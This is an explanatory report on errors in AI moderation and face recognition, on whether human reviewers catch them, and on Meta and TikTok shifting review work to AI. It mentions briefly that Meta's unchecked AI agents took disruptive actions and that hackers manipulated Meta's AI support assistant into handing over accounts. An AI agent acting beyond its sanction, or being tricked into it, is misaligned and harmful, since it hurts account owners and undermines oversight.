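The best-known evidence of dialect bias is from 2019, when Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The bias came from the people who labelled the training data. When the researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was probably written in, the labellers became less likely to call it offensive. The finding doesn't give an error rate for today's LLMs, but inspectors can test for dialect bias by writing the same harmless message in several dialects and comparing how often the system flags each version.

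Moderation errors can differ by language. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. It found that Meta enforced its rules too heavily on Arabic posts and more often left up Hebrew posts that broke them. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so only Arabic speakers were exposed to the classifier's mistakes.

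Political bias is harder to establish because a difference in removals may reflect a difference in behaviour. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag during the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended by mid-2021 as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions.

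The study does not prove that Twitter was neutral. A direct test would take random samples of removed and surviving posts from each side, hide who wrote them, and ask a politically mixed panel to apply the written rule. Bias would show up as a higher share of wrongful removals on one side, or a higher share of violations left up on the other.

### Whose label counts as correct

That test depends on the panel agreeing, and people often disagree about offensive speech. Suppose three people label each of 1,000 posts. All three call 20 posts hateful, exactly two call another 30 hateful, and only one calls a further 50 hateful. A model flags these 100 posts and no others.

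| A post counts as hateful if | Correct flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one labeller objects | 100 | 100% |
| At least two object | 50 | 50% |
| All three object | 20 | 20% |

Most studies take the majority's label as correct, so a flag can be counted as a "false positive" even when a minority of labellers had good reason to object to the post. For example, one of three labellers may belong to the group under attack and recognise an insult that the other two miss.

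Labellers also disagree in systematic ways. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that labellers with more racist attitudes were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Choosing different labellers would change both a system's measured accuracy and which group appears to suffer from its errors.

Even a change in reviewer training can alter the figures. Meta estimated that adult nudity and sexual activity made up 0.09% to 0.11% of views on Instagram in its latest report, up from 0.06% to 0.07%. It attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which affected how people labelled the samples. An outsider who saw only the percentages would have concluded that the software was missing more of this content.

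Meta says that its next reports will also use AI to help measure how common violations are. This could allow much larger samples, but if similar models remove posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes, which the statistics would then miss. To guard against this, a platform can have several people label part of each sample without seeing the model's answer, and publish how often they agree with one another and with the model. If two trained people agree on only 80% of posts, a platform that claims its software is 95% accurate needs to explain who decided the correct label for the posts they disagreed on.

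## Testing whether human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Operators of error-prone systems often answer criticism by saying that a person checks every alert. The Home Office said so about its biased database search, and Amazon added human review after its million false reports. Researchers can test whether human review catches errors by showing people an algorithm's wrong results and counting how often they correct them.

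### How a machine's answer changes a person's

Automation bias takes two forms. Someone may act on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in a 1999 experiment, in which people with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one.

Agreeing with a good tool is sensible, so a test for bias has to compare how people handle the cases the machine gets wrong with how they would have handled the same cases alone.

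In 2018, Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes by asking them to compare pairs of faces. Each pair carried an on-screen label, such as "same" or "different", like the output of an automated passport gate. Most labels were correct. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes on the pairs with wrong labels.

John Howard and colleagues examined the cause in 2020, asking 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. The volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well with labels as without, so the labels had not made them look less carefully. But after seeing a "same" label, they accepted a weaker resemblance as a match. The effect was just as large when they believed the label came from a person. An officer who hears of a "match" from a colleague may therefore be swayed as easily as one who reads it on a screen.

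A score can have the same influence. In a 2025 experiment, Jeff Kukucka and colleagues asked 149 people to act as facial examiners and compare a suspect's photograph with three candidates that software had supposedly found. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. Participants tended to think the candidate with the high score looked most like the suspect, and they most often misidentified that person as the culprit.

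Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock ran five experiments, published in 2023, that tested how well people matched faces with and without help from a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. People did better with its help, but still worse than the system alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. They often missed its errors even when it erred only on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly without help.

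Better software can also make each remaining error harder for a person to catch, because errors become rarer. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger showed in 2014 that people missed a larger share of mismatched faces when 10% of pairs were mismatched than when half were. Letting people correct their answers or take a second look did not remove the effect. Reviewers of accurate software are in much the same position, since they may approve 50 correct alerts before they see a wrong one.

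### Examiners, officers and novices

Job titles are a poor guide to who can catch the machine's mistakes. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on lists of possible matches from a face recognition system that screens Australian passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups, but were still wrong about three times in ten.

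Jonathon Phillips and colleagues found a similar gap in 2018, using 20 difficult pairs of faces. Median accuracy was 0.93 for facial examiners and 0.68 for students, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The examiners had months to complete the test and could use their usual tools, unlike an officer on a street corner.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for combining people and machines. Averaging one examiner's ratings with those of the best algorithm gave more accurate results than averaging the ratings of two examiners. But the examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces separately. In most police work, the person sees the machine's choice first, so their judgment is not independent.

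Expertise does not remove the machine's influence either. In a study published in 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues slipped altered lists of computer-generated fingerprint candidates into the normal casework of 23 examiners. The examiners were more likely to wrongly match a print near the top of a list, even when the correct print appeared further down.

### Moderators and fact-checkers

Researchers have tested few working moderators. In 2024, Agostina Calabrese and colleagues gave professional moderators explanations of why a post might break the rules. The moderators often ignored general explanations, which had no effect on their speed. Structured explanations that pointed to the relevant parts of a post cut decision time by 7.4%. The main result was about speed, so it doesn't show how often moderators would overrule a wrong recommendation.

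In 2025, Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave people an AI assistant for checking factual claims. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They were better at judging when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence. A moderation tool could similarly show reviewers the relevant rule and the surrounding conversation without recommending a decision.

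In a 2025 online fact-checking experiment, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, but on the whole gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own judgement. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical of the AI could therefore make them reject more of its correct answers along with the wrong ones.

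Reviewers also catch fewer errors when rejecting a suggestion takes extra work. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Many review tools have this design flaw, since approving an alert takes one click while rejecting it requires a reason, a form or a supervisor's signature.

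### Green's argument and the reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that requiring it makes matters worse, because it lends legitimacy to flawed systems that agencies might otherwise have had to abandon and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the people overseeing the algorithms.

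Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the case before the agency adopted the system. Green does not want to remove the person and leave the algorithm in charge.

Some people do catch the machine's errors in real work. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike someone comparing two blurry faces, they also had information from the call and case records on which to base a disagreement.

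The wider evidence is mixed. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

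The hotline study is good evidence that human review can work, but Green's main claim is about the burden of proof, and the experiments support it. Review helps only sometimes, so an agency that relies on it should have to measure how well its own reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

US police departments often require officers to treat a face match only as a lead. Robert Dillon's case shows how little that rule can achieve. The account below comes mostly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which presents his side of an ongoing lawsuit.

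1. In November 2023, a man tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen that was showing the security footage. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.
2. The restaurant manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the suspect was a regular customer.
3. O'Connell circulated the pictures. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, received them and, according to O'Connell's notes, reported "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe that Walters did not mention the poor image quality, the other candidates or their scores.
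4. O'Connell telephoned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was him.
5. Another officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure.
6. A search of number-plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.
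7. After six months without further investigation, O'Connell applied for a warrant. He included the 93% figure and the manager's choice, but left out the phone call, the plate search, Dillon's distance from the restaurant and the fact that the suspect was a regular there.

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Police arrested Dillon at his home, and he spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). The two Jacksonville agencies told ABC News they could not comment.

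The 93% could have been a similarity score, but it was not the probability that the man was Dillon, and the real culprit may not have been in the database.

The manager's choice added very little evidence, though it seemed to confirm the match. In a line-up, police place the suspect's photograph among "fillers", pictures of people who resemble the suspect. The software had chosen Dillon because he looked like the man in the footage, while the fillers only had to look like Dillon. So Dillon was likely to look most like the man she remembered, whether or not he was guilty.

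The manager had also given O'Connell a reason to doubt her choice, since someone who lived 300 miles away was unlikely to be a regular customer. The plate search was weaker evidence, because plate readers miss cars and a suspect can borrow one, but the judge could have weighed it. Older footage or records of mobile orders might have identified the real culprit. Dillon's lawyers believe nobody asked for them.

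Officials had already warned against this use of the technology. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) reports that Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search and who is a defendant, told local news he would probably kick out an officer who offered a face match as probable cause. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs a face database used across Florida, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer for treating one as probable cause. The amended complaint no longer names the Pinellas office as a defendant. Both statements are sensible, but neither agency's warnings kept "93% match" out of the warrant application.

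### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In Fargo, North Dakota, a detective sought the warrant, but an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo had run the face search, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), which draws on the complaint of the arrested woman, Angela Lipps. The investigator searched with the photograph on a fake ID that a bank-fraud suspect had used, and the software returned one of Lipps's social media pictures as a potential lead.

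West Fargo's police chief later described the result as a "potential suspect with similar features", according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). If the department passed on the lead in those words, the cautious wording did not help. Fargo detectives also assumed that West Fargo had used the state's system, but the West Fargo department had bought separate software, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

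Lipps became a suspect after a Fargo detective compared the bank video with her social media accounts and driving licence. Her public defender told KFGO that there was little checking beyond that. Lipps's complaint lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman in the video. Lipps lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota.

Police arrested Lipps in July 2025. She was released on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Detectives could have looked for such records before seeking a warrant. She spent part of those months in a Tennessee jail while alleged probation violations from an unrelated case were resolved, so the false match may not explain her whole detention. She says she lost her home and car.

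The prosecutor's office had also reviewed the case before the arrest. Officials had by then reviewed the lead at least three times, but nobody had added evidence of where Lipps had been. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, admitted errors and issued temporary rules. Unit commanders must now approve and track each search, and only a state or federal body may run it. The rules, as Prairie Public lists them, do not specify what further evidence detectives need for a warrant, though Zibolski said a commander could suggest more steps.

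Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### How many cases are known

The best current count is at least 17 people in the United States. In July 2026, the ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in which police had relied on a false face match. At least two more have since come to light:

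- Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a 38-year-old man, "Nick", whom Jacksonville officers wrongly identified. The case cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter.
- Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a judge let his suit against the detective proceed, ruling that police cannot arrest someone on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

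The 15 include another Jacksonville case. Officers had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft he did not commit. He spent more than 50 days in jail, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026), but the ACLU puts it at nearly three months.

The true number is probably higher, because a wrongly arrested person may never learn that software was involved. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, describe how a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank told one Maryland county that the identification came from facial recognition, but not who had run the search. It told two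 other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized", so officers there had no obvious reason to suspect a software error. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never visited Maryland, spent six months in jail.

In all three arrests described in detail here, the match passed through another organisation before reaching the officer who acted on it. A department that audits only its own searches would miss such cases.

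Nobody knows how many searches US police have run or how many arrests followed, so an error rate can't be calculated from these seventeen cases. In more than half of the ACLU's 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a photo line-up built around the person the software had matched. Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, which fits the unequal error rates found in laboratory tests. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a *Washington Post* investigation that found officers arresting people based on a match without investigating further.

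### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can catch a mistake and still fail to prevent the harm. On 20 October 2025, a teenager was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged the crumpled bag as a possible firearm. The company's review team looked at the image and passed the alert to the school district.

The district's safety staff then examined it, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal did not know about the cancellation. She contacted the school's police officer, who called for help from the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the boy and searched him before finding the bag.

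The first reviewer approved a false alert and the second correctly rejected it, so a count of review decisions would include one success. But someone who could summon police had already received the warning and had not received the cancellation. Omnilert said its system had worked as designed. A safer design would hold the alert until the second review is done, or automatically send the cancellation to everyone who received the warning. Holding the alert would delay the response to a real gun, when a few minutes could matter.

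An inspector can run a drill to test whether people learn that a reviewer has canceled an alert. The inspector raises a false gun alert, has a reviewer cancel it, and five minutes later records who still believes there is a gun.

### What an approval rate can prove

Suppose that software raises 1,000 alerts and an independent audit finds that 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers approve 98%. They have rejected only 20 alerts, so even if every rejection was correct, at least 80 of the 100 errors got through. In general:

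errors that get through ≥ wrong alerts − rejected alerts

| Wrong alerts per 1,000 | Approval rate | Rejected | Errors that get through, at least | Largest share of errors reviewers can have caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 98% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 850 | 98% | 20 | 830 | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 90% | 100 | 0 | 100% |

This test can show that a check is bad, but not that it is good. The reviewers in the last row might have caught all 100 errors, or they might have rejected 100 alerts at random, which would have caught only about 10 errors and thrown out about 90 correct alerts.

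The error rate used in the calculation has to come from someone other than the original reviewers, because their own figures omit the errors they approve. One method is to have a second team judge a random sample of approved alerts without seeing the first decision. In the first row, a sample of 200 from the 980 approved alerts should contain about 16 errors. Allowing for chance, finding 16 would suggest between roughly 50 and 125 errors among all 980, enough to show that the review is failing.

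The same test gives a more favourable result for Google's hash matches. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 matches in 2024, which is compatible with careful review if at least 99.5% of the matches were correct. That accuracy is plausible for hash matching, but the same rejection rate for a grooming classifier would be alarming.

### What makes a review real

Fysh and Bindemann found in 2017 that people matched faces less accurately when the average time available fell from ten seconds towards two. People also accepted more mismatched faces as the session went on, so shift length matters too. Extra time will not help if the screen lacks the information needed to reject the alert. An inspector should compare the median review time with the time a careful colleague needs for the same cases.

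The evidence on reviewers' authority to refuse is indirect. Beck's experiment suggests that more errors get through when rejection is laborious, and the Allegheny staff show that people can overrule a machine even when they need approval. Neither study compared reviewers who had authority with reviewers who did not. Inspectors can ask for recent examples of refusals, and ask what happened to each case and whether the refusal counted against the reviewer's productivity target.

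Phillips's results support combining judgements that a person and a machine made separately. No comparable experiment has measured how many wrongful arrests an alibi check would prevent, but the case for requiring the check is strong. Bank records cleared Lipps, and a few questions about the "regular customer" should have raised doubts that Dillon was the suspect. Detroit and Indiana already bar police from arresting someone on a face match and a photo line-up alone. A useful rule would require at least one fact that does not depend on the person's appearance, such as a phone location, a payment or a fingerprint.

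**Hiding the machine's score.** Kukucka's experiment shows that a misleading score can do harm, and Jain's supports showing evidence without a verdict. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested related designs, such as making people decide before they saw the AI's answer. These designs reduced overreliance, but people liked them less. Police could remove the scores and shuffle the candidates, but the examiner would still know that software had selected every face. Adding photographs that the software did not select would make a face's inclusion less of a clue.

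Planted test cases are alerts whose correct answer the organisers already know. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted false alerts, their estimated catch rate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. Planted true alerts are also necessary, or a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Nobody should plant an alert where it could send armed police to a school. Airports use a version of this method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Planted cases may also improve reviewers' performance. In laboratory searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 30% of targets when they appeared 1% of the time and 7% when they appeared half the time. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped.

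There is little evidence on whether publishing rejection rates changes how reviewers behave, but it lets outsiders run the calculation above if the operator also publishes the audited error rate for each type of alert. A rejection rate should never become a target, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting alerts at random. Publishing the results of planted cases alongside it would expose that.

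## Deciding which moderation work to hand to AI

Testing reviewers may also show that software does part of their job better than they do. A platform then has to decide which categories to automate, what tests the software must pass first, which decisions to leave with people, and how many reviewers to keep in case the software fails. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case.

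### Meta's plan and its job cuts

In March 2026, Meta announced that more advanced AI would take over much of its content enforcement over the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently outperformed current methods. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that staff compare the AI's decisions with those of the most experienced reviewers before deployment, and track its accuracy afterwards. People still write the rules, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle reports to the police.

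The condition is reasonable, but neither announcement gives a pass mark or lists the languages tested. The test is also easier to pass where the existing review is weaker, so a mediocre system could pass in a language with few trained reviewers.

Meta has shifted review work to LLMs quickly. By June, they were handling half of the requests that once went to human reviewers, and the company was aiming for 90% for some content types by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Both figures are shares of review work, not of jobs, although the headline of Hutchinson's article on the same report, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026), wrongly presents the 90% as a share of staff.

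The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its AI investments. Meta denies this and says it wants better quality. A cheaper system can be better too, but a savings target puts pressure on whoever decides whether the AI is good enough. One insider said there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

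Contractors are losing work first. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the firms that have supplied Meta with moderators. Meta also cut about 8,000 of its own jobs in May, roughly 10% of its staff. The cuts reached its integrity teams, which work on platform safety, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by APC, a network of civil-society groups.

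Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (August 2026) found that Meta executives had considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. They had also planned a second round of layoffs for November, but Zuckerberg cancelled it hours before the first round. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, Meta declined to say which teams faced the 60% scenario, so the figure is not evidence that it planned such cuts for moderators.

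The investigation is more relevant to how closely people need to watch AI. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* describes an internal post from April warning that unchecked AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) were taking large-scale, disruptive actions. Major technical and security incidents rose 40% in a year. The post appears to concern Meta's internal systems, not its moderation, but Meta is now reducing the number of people who check its moderation software.

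### Which work suits software

Some moderation work is too large for people to do. Meta (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that software found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That is about 12 million accounts a day. Barrett's figures for 2020 imply that each moderator reviewed about 200 items a day, so checking that many accounts would take some 60,000 people, four times the workforce then. The 99.9% doesn't measure how many of the accounts were really fake, so people who wrongly lose genuine accounts still need a way to get them back.

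For other work, the choice depends on how clear the rule is, whether the post itself contains the evidence, and how much harm a mistake can do before somebody corrects it. One reasonable division is:

| Work | What favours software | What to keep for people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of files already judged | Matching is fast and accurate | Checks of the list of banned files |
| Spam and fake accounts | Enormous volume | Appeals |
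| Scams and drug sales | Tactics change quickly, and the clues may be spread over many accounts | Checks on samples of removals and of posts left up |
| Graphic violence | People are spared repeated viewing | News and human-rights footage |
| Hate speech, satire and slang | Wide language coverage | Borderline posts, judged by people who know the language |
| Closing accounts and reporting users to the police | Speed, when someone is in danger | The decision itself, or an immediate review if software has to act first |

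Meta's early tests suggest why software can outperform people at some moderation work. One system detected a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which can look harmless to a reviewer on its own. Another stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which its review teams had caught. Meta also says its AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

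Results for a single category are more useful than a company-wide average, because a platform can automate the categories in which AI does better than humans and hold off on the rest. In May 2025, Meta claimed better-than-human performance only for "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, but Meta chose which results to publish.

### What the error figures can show

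Meta's main evidence is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. Meta repeated those figures in reply to a Guardian report of 25 November 2026, in which employees criticised the change. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) and *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) both summarise that report. The Guardian report also includes Repro Uncensored's count of account takedowns. Repro Uncensored is a group that tracks online censorship.

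| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta: 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found | The AI did better than people on average in Meta's tests | Whether it did worse in some languages, or made more serious mistakes |
| Meta: under 0.1% of all content wrongly removed | Any one post is unlikely to be removed by mistake | How often a removal is wrong |
| Meta: a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | One fault can cause a sudden jump in errors | How many people it affected, since Meta gave no duration |
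| Staff: skeleton teams, and AI that misses nuance outside English | Where to look for problems that an average hides | How common those problems are |
| Repro Uncensored: 657 account takedowns in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025 | The group is recording takedowns about six times as fast | Whether the takedowns were wrong, or whether AI caused them |

Meta's comparison with people could mean, for example, that if reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, an AI would make 13% fewer wrongful removals and 10% more correct ones. It would then remove 1,077 posts, 990 of them correctly, raising precision from 90% to 92%. The gain is modest, but a company could not normally get both improvements just by moving a threshold.

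The example assumes that "mistakes" means wrongful removals, which Meta did not make clear. It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Meta gave the same two numbers in June and November, and heise reported in June that Meta had told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. A platform needs to repeat the test when it changes models.

The 0.1% is a share of everything posted, but Meta acknowledges in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten was wrong. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Together, that is about 570,000 a day.

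In late 2025, Meta put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). LLMs were taking over much of the reviewing by then, so this is the best evidence against a general collapse in accuracy.

Precision can also improve because a company enforces less. Meta began allowing more speech in January 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that it had since cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. That was before the AI programme of 2026. Precision also doesn't measure whether the rules protect anyone, because leaving up a comment counts as a correct decision if looser rules allow it. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports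 that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found four times as many hateful comments on Facebook as in 2025.

Suppose Meta usually had 570,000 false positives a day and its bug doubled that number for three days. The bug would add 1.7 million wrongful removals, which would be obvious in daily figures but would raise the quarter's total by only about 3%.

The employees who spoke to The Guardian can see problems that an average leaves out, though they may not be typical and some may fear for their own jobs. Some teams have lost half their staff, and one insider who tried to contact certain teams about an issue found that they no longer existed. Meta could answer the complaint about languages by publishing its precision for each language.

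Repro Uncensored's count could have risen because more people heard of the group, because political events led to more disputed posts, or because wrongful bans increased. To find out, outsiders would need monthly figures for how many accounts Meta disabled and restored, and how many owners appealed.

### Rare mistakes that cost the most

An average that counts every mistake equally can improve while the worst mistakes become more common. In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than people.

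| | Human reviewers | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts wrongly removed | 99,900 | 86,700 |
| Accounts wrongly closed | 100 | 300 |
| All mistakes | 100,000 | 87,000 |

The AI wrongly removes 13,200 fewer posts but wrongly closes 200 more accounts. If closing an account does more than 66 times as much harm as removing a post, the AI does more harm overall. Closing an account could easily do that much harm to someone who runs a business through it.

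In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) recounts several cases from *The New York Times*. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected Hanson's appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts, and she couldn't get them back until the newspaper intervened.

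Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. This is a fair defence of the new models, but it doesn't explain why the appeals failed. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, whereas under Meta's plan people make the final decision on disabled accounts. Meta could clear this up by publishing the share of account appeals that a person looked at. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition for human review of appeals, and the Oversight Board is examining how Meta disables accounts.

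Hackers can also trick software that has power over accounts. In 2026, they used Meta's AI support assistant to get into Instagram accounts, about 20,000 according to Hutchinson and 34,000 according to Constantin. An owner who loses an account this way may be banned for what the hacker posts. To tell the owner from the hacker, a reviewer needs the login history as well as the offending post.

### TikTok's cuts

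TikTok announced in August 2025 that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automation. The 97% figure is a share of removals, so it is not comparable with Meta's share of review requests.

Dismissed moderators have taken legal action over the cuts. A ruling could establish whether TikTok treated them lawfully, but not how well software does their work. The company's quarterly figures offer some evidence of how well it does. The figures below come from The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*, Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and IT-Online.

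| Quarter | Videos removed | Removed by automation | Reinstated, as a share of removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2025 | 189 million | 87% | 3.9% |
| October to December 2025 | 175 million | 87% | 4.8% |
| January to March 2026 | 184 million | 97% | 4.8% |

Between the last two quarters, removals by other means fell by nearly three-quarters, from 22.7 million to 6 million. A drop this sudden may partly reflect a new way of counting. The share of videos reinstated barely moved, so there was no jump in successful appeals like the one at YouTube in 2020. This is mildly reassuring, but the reinstatement share doesn't account for people who did not appeal or harmful videos that nobody removed.

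The word "automation" can also cover different arrangements, but TikTok's report to EU regulators is more specific. Its systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. Platforms should publish that figure for each type of violation, along with the share of decisions that human reviewers later overturned.

### What automation can spare people

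Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton that moderators see terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2024, a Kenyan doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing the company. The injury can clearly be severe, but these diagnoses don't measure how common it is, because people who sue are not a random sample.

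Preventing that injury is a good reason to automate repetitive viewing, even if the software is no more accurate than people. But cutting the number of reviewers doesn't necessarily make the job safer for those who stay. If software takes the easy cases, each remaining reviewer may spend more of the day on the worst ones. A platform should therefore track how much disturbing material each person sees, not only the total across all reviewers.

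Speed matters most when a scam or live video can do harm before a reviewer sees it. Software can also be more consistent than thousands of contractors who each interpret a rule slightly differently.

AI can also cover more languages. Before anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy it hired. APC reports that the violence killed three people and destroyed 232 homes, and treats the episode as a warning against cutting staff. The episode also supports using software that can read every Sinhala post, provided that Sinhala speakers check its work.

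### Losing the labels that check the AI

A moderator's decision about whether a post breaks a rule is also a label that the company can use to train or test software. Meta's LLMs learned partly from people's past decisions on appeals, according to heise. If software makes those decisions instead, the company gets fewer new human labels, while slang, scams and the rules keep changing. The company could train new models on the decisions of old ones, but the new models might repeat the old models' mistakes.

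In its latest report, Meta credits LLMs with reducing adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had also planned to use AI to measure such content, so similar models may have both removed it and helped estimate how much remained.

Checking the AI requires far fewer people than reviewing everything. The number of randomly chosen removals that people must label to estimate precision is roughly

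n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

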